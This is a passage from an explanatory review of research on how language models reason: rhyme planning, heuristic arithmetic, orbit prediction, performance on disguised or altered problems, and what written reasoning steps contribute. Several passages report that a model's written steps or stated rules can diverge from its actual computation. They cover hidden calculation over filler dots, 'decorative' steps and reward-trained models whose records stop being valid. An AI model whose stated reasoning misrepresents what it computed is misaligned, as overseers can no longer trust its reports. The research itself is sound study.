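Outsiders could not repeat this work, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result to the model's activity at a single position at the end of the first line. All but a few of the weakest models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally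 rhymed correctly.

The steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Without steering, Gemma2 9B, an open Google model, wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether such words make the rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Even without the first line to rhyme with, it chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

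Maar and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary questions. When they steered a model from answering "eye" to answering "heart", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. In Gemma2 9B, changing only two attention heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect on rhymes in four couplets.

These results show that training on next-token prediction can produce computation about words further ahead. A plausible reason is that this computation lowers the loss. Poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a good guess at the rhyme helps predict the words before it. Still, choosing a rhyme is a modest kind of planning, and Maar and colleagues point out that much simpler programs have written rhymed verse. These results don't show that models can work out a long sequence of actions that depend on one another.

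### Many narrow rules

The network for modular addition used one compact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues examined ordinary arithmetic in four general language models and found that most of the important neurons in the arithmetic circuit instead followed narrow rules, or heuristics. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Each rule slightly raised the probability of the correct answer, and together they usually made it the most probable.

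About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for accurate answers. Of these neurons, 91% matched a rule that a person would recognise. Switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time reduced accuracy on problems where that rule applied from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The remaining rules were often enough to keep the answer right. When the model made mistakes, it had plenty of relevant rules, but their combined support for the correct answer tended to be slightly weaker.

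Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The same rules cover many sums, so a model can interpolate well, but the rules may not work on numbers outside the familiar range. The column method was unlikely from the start because these models do not receive digits separately. Llama3-8B, for example, reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token. The researchers say that models which read one digit at a time might work differently.

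This is consistent with the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" are also heuristics, and Lindsey and colleagues call them that. The exception is the network trained only on modular addition. Its neat algorithm is a poor guide to how arithmetic works in a model whose training text contains only a tiny share of sums.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) question whether people reason so differently from such models. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. In one, Ali turns on the stove while the soup is either on the stove or on the table. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove, but when it was on the table, both often failed to choose "colder" over "warmer". People averaged 71% across all the problems.

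The researchers then looked inside models and found some neurons that responded to a problem's abstract structure and others that responded to its content. The content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the resemblance to human answers, which supports the researchers' view that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. The experiment explains why models resemble people, but not why they answer correctly. Two of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less, so they may reach correct answers in some other way.

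### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Physicists usually want more from a model than rules that work on familiar cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has also learned the law behind them.

The researchers simulated solar systems with up to ten planets, using Newton's laws but ignoring the pull between planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Because a planet moves little between observations, that figure alone could be misleading. But the network was also accurate 100 steps ahead, where its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

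The researchers also tested what the network carried over to new tasks. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. A network that had organised its knowledge around these quantities should easily learn other quantities that depend on them. The researchers made 100 datasets of such quantities, each with 100 examples, and trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

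The most direct test had the network predict forces. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After further training on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

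Positions alone cannot reveal the force on a light planet, because the force depends on the planet's mass but the orbit hardly does. To make the test possible, the researchers gave the network two known forces from every test system, which left only the distance to account for. The comparison still slightly favors the oracle, which received the masses directly. The oracle's success shows that the formula search works, but not that a network could do as well from positions.

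Liu and colleagues found a more basic problem in the same network. Probes recovered the planets' coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The network's representation of position was too imprecise to give the accurate distances it needed to compute the force. Liu and colleagues also probed their own force-computing and ellipse-fitting networks. In the first, which saw only the two most recent positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. In the second, which saw 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost as precisely, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

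That last figure shows how probes can mislead. A researcher who probed the second network only for force would have found a fairly good match, although the network was fitting ellipses. The ellipse network also had the lower prediction error in this experiment, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing by prediction error would have meant choosing the network without Newton's law.

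Scientists can therefore learn more about a network by testing it on new tasks that knowing a law should make easy than by checking its predictions. But someone looking for an unknown law has no oracle to compare the network with and may not know which quantities to probe for. Even a network that computes forces does not produce an equation. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate program would have to search the network's activity for simple relationships and turn them into formulas.

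The original experiment also included a small test of three general reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contains plenty of physics. The researchers gave them an orbit with ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Evidently, a model can learn a law from text and still fail to recognise it in unlabelled data. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

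### How far the methods reach

Interventions can establish that a mechanism exists. When replacing a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changes its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the model almost certainly used a representation of the state on that prompt. One such case is enough to refute the claim that language models only retrieve whole answers.

Showing how a model usually works is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Their substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly and doesn't explain why attention moves information from one position to another. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

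Failing to find a mechanism in a network is weak evidence that it has none. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, unlike the few that suffice for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the method of analysis. In the arithmetic these networks learned, every number except zero is a power of one base number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analyzing the network in terms of these exponents revealed an orderly procedure much like the one for addition. A researcher who had stopped before this step might have reported that the network had no clear algorithm.

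Results from one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. Results also vary with model size. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in larger models. The largest model in their study has 32 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model.

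Another limit is that interventions require a model's weights, which the companies behind the leading proprietary models do not release. Studdiford and Lupyan could compare the answers of four proprietary models with those of people, but they could not alter the models' neurons. For most researchers, the only way to study the strongest models is to vary the questions and see how the answers change.

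## How performance changes on unfamiliar problems

If a model solves a familiar problem but fails on an unfamiliar one that needs the same procedure, it was probably relying on something narrower than that procedure. But a problem can be unfamiliar in several ways, and what a failure implies depends on which.

### Inside and outside the training data

Interpolation has an exact geometric definition. Each training example is treated as a point, with one coordinate for each of its properties. A new case is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of these points and an extrapolation if it lies outside. If the only property is temperature, the hull is the range from the lowest temperature in the data to the highest. With two properties, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The same definition applies in any number of dimensions.

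The convex hull test seems to work well for sums. If each sum is a point whose coordinates are the two numbers being added, and the training text is full of three-digit sums, then 213 + 346 falls inside the hull of the training examples and a sum of two forty-digit numbers falls far outside it.

A new example is less likely to fall inside the hull of the training examples when examples have many properties. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) draws on a theorem about points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, or roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation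 (REx)* (2020) also explains. The outermost 5% of a circle's radius contains about 10% of its area, but the outermost 5% of a 100-dimensional ball's radius contains 99.4% of its volume.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs and handwritten digits. They used a trained image network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, more than 90% of new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 numbers, at most 14% did.

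If interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, almost any new prompt would count as extrapolation, even 213 + 346, because large language models represent each token with thousands of numbers. The claim that models only interpolate would then be false, but for a trivial reason that applies equally to a program that sorts photographs. Whether a prompt lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly.

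A problem can be new in different ways. Its surface details may be new, as when a school problem about trains becomes one about ferries. It may require a new combination of familiar facts, as when a model knows which state Dallas is in and what the capital of Texas is but has never had to use them together. Or the rule may be new, as when someone asks for a sum in a rarely used number system. Which of these applies depends on what the solver already knows. An unusual number system is only a surface change to someone who understands place value, but someone who has memorised sums can't rely on the answers they learned.

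### Addition in base 9

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 15, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 43. Apart from carrying at nine, the procedure is the one children learn for ordinary addition.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of several bases and asked it to think step by step. It got 98% right in base 10 and 39% in base 9. Without the request for steps, it got 100% and 23%. Misunderstanding the instruction explains little of the gap, because GPT-4 could name the next number after a given one in base 9 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. So accuracy depended more on how common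 a base was than on how close it was to 10.

Addition was one of 11 tasks. In another, GPT-4 had to judge whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time with the normal starting position, and 54% of the time when knights and bishops had swapped places.

But GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so it had not simply memorised sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. This fits the evidence from inside networks, which rely heavily on narrow rules that cover many cases.

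Later models do much better. In a small experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini solved all ten number problems, whether or not they were in base 10. In a harder test, described in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight small and mid-sized open reasoning models numbers of up to ten digits and let each model try every problem 32 times. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 tries.

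The repeated attempts also distinguish a model that lacks a method from one that has a method but carries it out unreliably, since both can score near zero on a single attempt. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. It never succeeded at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

Models sometimes do arithmetic in an unfamiliar base by converting the numbers to a familiar one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows a reasoning model working out 66 + 50, both written in base 7. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146. This general method is valid, and many people would choose it, but it takes more steps than adding directly in base 7, so the model has more chances to make a mistake.

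### Planning in disguised words

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. Kambhampati's group created a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but replaces words such as "block" and "stack" with unrelated ones. An ordinary planning program doesn't use the meanings of the words, so the change doesn't affect its performance.

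Early language models solved far fewer problems when the problems were disguised. According to figures that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved up to 36% of the ordinary problems but at most 2% of the disguised ones. People without special training solved 78% of the ordinary problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that o1-preview solved 37.3% when random strings replaced the words, and that a conventional planner solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

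Those problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked each plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all objects, actions and relationships.

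| Solver | Solved with ordinary words (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a leading planning program) | 234 | 234 |

The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did recognise some of the disguised domains, as a sceptic might suspect. Corrêa and colleagues found in its chain of thought that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never identified the other four.

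The disguise reduced the number of problems the model solved from 141 to 134 (5%) in the domains it did not recognise, and from 104 to 97 (7%) in those it did. If recognition explained the model's success, the loss should have been much larger in the unrecognised domains. Also, recognising Sokoban when every name is a random string requires matching the problem by its structure, which is what the disguise was meant to test.

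A problem's wording still affects performance somewhat. All the language models in the table did worse without meaningful words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens to compensate. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The model found plans close to the shortest possible both in Blocksworld and when the same kind of problem was presented as an abstract graph, but it scored lower on the graphs, probably because its training had not included that form of the problem.

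Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval correctly predicted that disguising a problem would lower models' performance. The latest models in this comparison still do worse on disguised problems, but the drop has shrunk from nearly total to about 6%. Retrieval by wording therefore explains little of what the strongest model does. Performance can also fall on puzzles that need very long solutions, but the length itself also makes them harder.

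### Smaller kiwis and unlikely sentences

Performance can also fall after changes that a person would hardly notice. In 2024 a group at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of school mathematics problems in which the names and numbers can be varied. Changing only these lowered the models' accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that the models had partly adapted to the original, widely published problems.

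Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65 percentage points for some models and by 17 for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. A plausible explanation is that school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed, so using every number normally works. The models are now old, and the smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that reasoning models are less easily misled.

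*Embers of Autoregression*, by the cognitive scientist Tom McCoy and colleagues, tests a weakness that follows more directly from next-token prediction. Its best-known task is a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The probabilities it had learned from English text biased its output towards wording that was more likely than the correct answer.

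In a follow-up study, o1 was much more accurate, but it still did better on likely answers and needed fewer tokens to reach them. This kind of error is a problem for scientists because a model that reads data less reliably when the result is unexpected will do worst on the most important observations.

### Riddles with the trick removed

One familiar riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the plain reading is correct. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered six of the questions.

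The models correctly answered 84.9% of the real riddles but 50.7% of the altered ones, while people correctly answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 91% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

Memory was part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of retrieval, because a general weakness at riddles would hurt performance on both versions.

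The scores on the real riddles don't compare people and models on equal terms, because the study excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had often memorized it. The altered riddles allow a fairer comparison, and people did clearly better on them. But none of the models used a reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to the plain reading when it should have. The results are better evidence about models that answer quickly than about models that write at length first.

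Reasoning models can have the opposite problem. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares textbook logic with everyday judgement. One example argues that, because 2 + 2 is not 5, a blue car is outside if 2 + 2 equals 5. In classical logic, any "if" statement with a false first part is true, so the argument is valid. Most people would reject it because the car has nothing to do with the sum. But people accept "You may have cake or fruit; therefore you may have cake", which is not valid in standard formal systems.

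The researchers wrote 200 arguments following ten such patterns and tested seven open models, four of them reasoning models. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where logic and everyday judgement agreed, but on arguments like the one about the blue car, they agreed with everyday judgement close to 0% of the time. In several cases, models that wrote out their steps but had no reasoning training came closer to everyday judgement than the reasoning models did, even when both had started from the same base model. Telling the models to judge by common sense helped only partly, whereas telling them to use formal logic worked well.

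The researchers supplied the everyday answers themselves, without testing members of the public. The reasoning models were also arguably right, since the question was whether the conclusion follows. Still, the results rule out the idea that models always follow familiar content and ignore form, because these models applied a formal rule to content that makes most people abandon it. Both the riddles and the logic problems show that models can have difficulty choosing a method even when they would carry out either one correctly.

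Choosing is even harder when a question has no fixed form. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could trace the consequences of imagined changes to the world. All were far from perfect, but they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows. That is encouraging for scientific uses, although scoring an open-ended answer takes more judgement than checking a plan.

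### Puzzles that each have their own rule

The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a solver can work out an unstated rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a stored answer helps little.

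Scores on these puzzles have risen very quickly. In May 2025 *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, introduced a harder set and reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same set, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with interactive environments, where the solver has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, a result ARC Prize verified.

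That perfect score came from a test set-up (the software that passes the environment to the model and returns the model's moves) adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. The standard figures are better for comparing models, but the gap of about 30 points also means that a model can fail an unfamiliar task because of how the software presents it, rather than because it cannot find the rule.

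These scores are evidence against the view of Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues that models lack a linguist's ability to analyse an unknown language. A model needs a similar ability to work in an environment whose rules it hasn't been given, though only within a small artificial world.

A model can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule. For *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Melanie Mitchell and other researchers at the Santa Fe Institute gave models simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around a basic concept, and asked them to state the rule as well as give the answer. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface shortcuts more often than people's did and captured the intended concept less often. For example, "keep the largest shape" might give the right grid in a puzzle where the intended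 rule is "keep the shape in front."

The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of the rule it used, because its explanation may not match its computation, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59. A more direct test is to build new grids on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Scientists similarly look for experiments where two theories predict different results.

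### How different are people?

People's accuracy also depends on a problem's content. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, although they can state the rule for telling odd from even. In their experiment, people judged whether something north of a person was still north after the person turned around. Turning around doesn't change the answer, but people were right 64% of the time about a distant place such as Milwaukee and 58% of the time about a nearby object such as a painting. A language model was also less accurate about the nearby object.

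People's answers also depend on a problem's content, and carelessness does not explain this. When a second group of 70 people later saw the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their errors, and some justified them. If sensitivity to content proved that a system does not reason, it would prove that people do not reason either. So a drop in a model's score on a reworded problem is not enough to show that the model only matches patterns.

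But the comparison does not show that people and models fail for the same reasons. On the altered riddles they failed in opposite directions. GPT-4's drops were also much larger than the difference between the city and the painting. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would manage base 9 given enough time, because someone can have an ability without using it reliably under pressure. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test people.

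Models should get the same allowance. With 32 attempts, a very small model got nearly all of its three-digit base-7 additions right at least once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made up for the missing words by writing more. Few existing studies make a fair comparison, which would give people and models the same unfamiliar problem, let both work at length, and record which errors remain.

### Contamination and borrowed procedures

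Researchers alter problems largely to get around contamination. The simplest check for contamination, used in the riddle study, is to give the model the beginning of a question and see whether it continues the question word for word. This check works without access to the training data, but it can miss a question that appeared there as a paraphrase or translation.

Corrêa and colleagues wrote new questions, which is safer, but a new question may still be of a familiar kind. A developer who trains a model on thousands of puzzles in the style of a test makes the test easier for the model, even without copying any of its questions. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in ARC scores came from such training. This would hardly matter in ordinary research, since scientists also practise on similar problems, but it matters when someone uses the score to predict how a model will do on a kind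 of problem nobody has prepared it for.

Studying what a model learns from its training text requires access to that text, which Laura Ruis and co-authors had for *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They took a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and estimated how much each document in it influenced each of the models' answers. Some questions were factual, and others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

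The answer to a factual question often appeared in the documents that most influenced the model's response, but the answer to a mathematical question almost never did. Each factual question depended largely on its own set of documents, while the same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many mathematical questions of the same type. These documents often showed how to get a solution, with a formula or a piece of code. A page that explains how to calculate a slope can help the model calculate any slope, including one that no document mentions.

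This finding supports neither extreme position. The models answered the mathematical questions using procedures learned from worked examples, as a teacher hopes students will, rather than by looking up stored answers. But those procedures were already in the text. The study covered simple problems, fairly small models and a small part of the training data, and its measure of influence is an estimate. It also cannot show whether a model could devise a method that no document contained. A model trained only on text from before a discovery would allow a more direct test.

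## What the written steps contribute

Many of the models that did best on unfamiliar problems wrote at length before they answered. The writing might help because each step supplies a result that the next one needs, or only because a longer text lets the network do more computation. Researchers have tested these explanations by replacing the steps with dots, swapping them for steps from unrelated problems, and altering the numbers in them.

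### Why a network needs to write things down

A transformer puts every token through the same stack of layers, whether the next token completes a proverb or solves an equation. Each layer can use results from lower layers, including those at earlier positions in the text, but not from higher ones. If a calculation has more successive stages than the layers can carry out, the network has to output a token before the calculation is finished. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token that comes out at the top goes back in at the bottom, and the calculation can continue from there.

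Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text describes 100 shuffles that each rearrange all the cups. Writing down the ball's position after each shuffle reduces the problem to 100 easy look-ups. A network that has to answer immediately can use fewer layers by combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 100 shuffles and 20 for a million, but the network has a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment on combining rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, the transformers' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing.

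Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the steps add. Earlier research had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. This narrow class still includes adding and multiplying numbers of any length, because a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel. Following the cups is almost certainly outside it, although the proof depends on the standard conjecture that certain classes of problems are different.

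| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the ball under the cups |
| About n² | Decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

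An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most everyday algorithms do, including those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route on a map. To prove the result, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, confirms this and adds that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps.

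These theorems refute the argument that a system can't carry out a general algorithm because it produces one token at a time. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and the proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual design. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a polynomial number of steps can be far too many to run on a large model in practice.

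### Dots in place of words

In the theory, written tokens help because they carry results forward. A row of dots can't do this, because it is the same whatever the network has computed. Yet Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a problem on which dots worked as well as written steps.

The researchers trained a small transformer with 34 million weights on 10 million lists of short digit strings. The model had to say whether any three strings in a list had digits that summed to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. With 12 strings in a list, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing on this task, and 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer.

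Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. One position can add the first and second strings while another adds the first and third, because neither sum depends on the other. The next layer can then check whether any remaining string completes a triple. Following the cups is different because each step depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots is still confined to TC⁰, so dots can't replace a written record of where the ball is.

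The network was also slow to learn to use the dots. It succeeded when half of its training examples had the sums of pairs written out where the dots would be. After training on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Training on steps that depended on earlier steps, as the steps in most human working do, didn't help it use dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots on standard tests.

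Some larger models now benefit from dots without special training to use them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two such open models without letting them write out any working. On systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved from 21% to 24%.

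Brauer and colleagues could read the hidden calculation from the network's activity. In questions about two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing. In a simpler one-fact task, the researchers copied the activity at the dots from one question into another. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

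A model can therefore do several stages of a calculation without showing any of them in its text. But it used dots and written steps differently. With dots, the network spread its ordinary calculation over more positions, whereas with written steps, each intermediate result appeared in the network's activity just before the model wrote it down.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group asked whether the written steps have to be about the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in the group trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They used mazes because a program can check every step, which is nearly impossible for the pages of English that a large reasoning model produces.

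The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled to reach it and the direct distance from it to the goal. Its record shows every cell it added to the list and every cell it finished with. The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths, and a second on the same mazes with both the paths and the A* records. They trained a third on the same data as the second, but with each record swapped for one from a different maze.

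On new mazes of the same kind, the model with no records found a correct path 10.0% of the time, the model with the right records 79.9%, and the model with swapped records 83.3%. On a second, more cave-like kind of maze, the success rate was 56.2% with the right records and 89.1% with swapped ones. The models with swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were solving, even when they found the path.

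Reinforcement learning widened the gap between steps and answers. When the researchers took the cave model with the right records and rewarded it for finding correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the proportion of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not encourage the model to keep its steps valid.

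These results refute the idea that steps help only by teaching a model a sound method. The researchers changed the training data, and each model then wrote its own steps in the style it had learned. They did not take a working model and replace its steps with nonsense, as popular accounts sometimes suggest. A model trained on correct records might well depend on them. In the first kind of maze, 97.7% of such a model's correct paths came with a fully valid record. The model also writes its long path one move at a time, so it can do some of the step-by-step work in the answer itself.

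The experiments also cast doubt on using the length of the written steps as a measure of effort. On familiar mazes, the model trained on the correct records tended to write more when A* needed more steps (a correlation of 0.40), but on unfamiliar mazes there was almost no relationship (0.02). A model trained on complicated mazes often failed when the grid had no walls, and sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit.

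### Which steps change the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested how much individual steps affect the answers of full-sized reasoning models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They then repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The second test is needed because a step that affects the answer can appear not to when the earlier steps already contain the same information.

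A step's score is the average size of the two changes. If altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.65 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.40 when they are not, its score is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005.

By this measure, about 30% to 60% of steps were decorative on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, depending on the model. In the latest version of the study, which covers models from 2026, the figure was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, after the researchers altered the model's earlier numbers, it wrote a correct check but didn't use it and gave the wrong answer.

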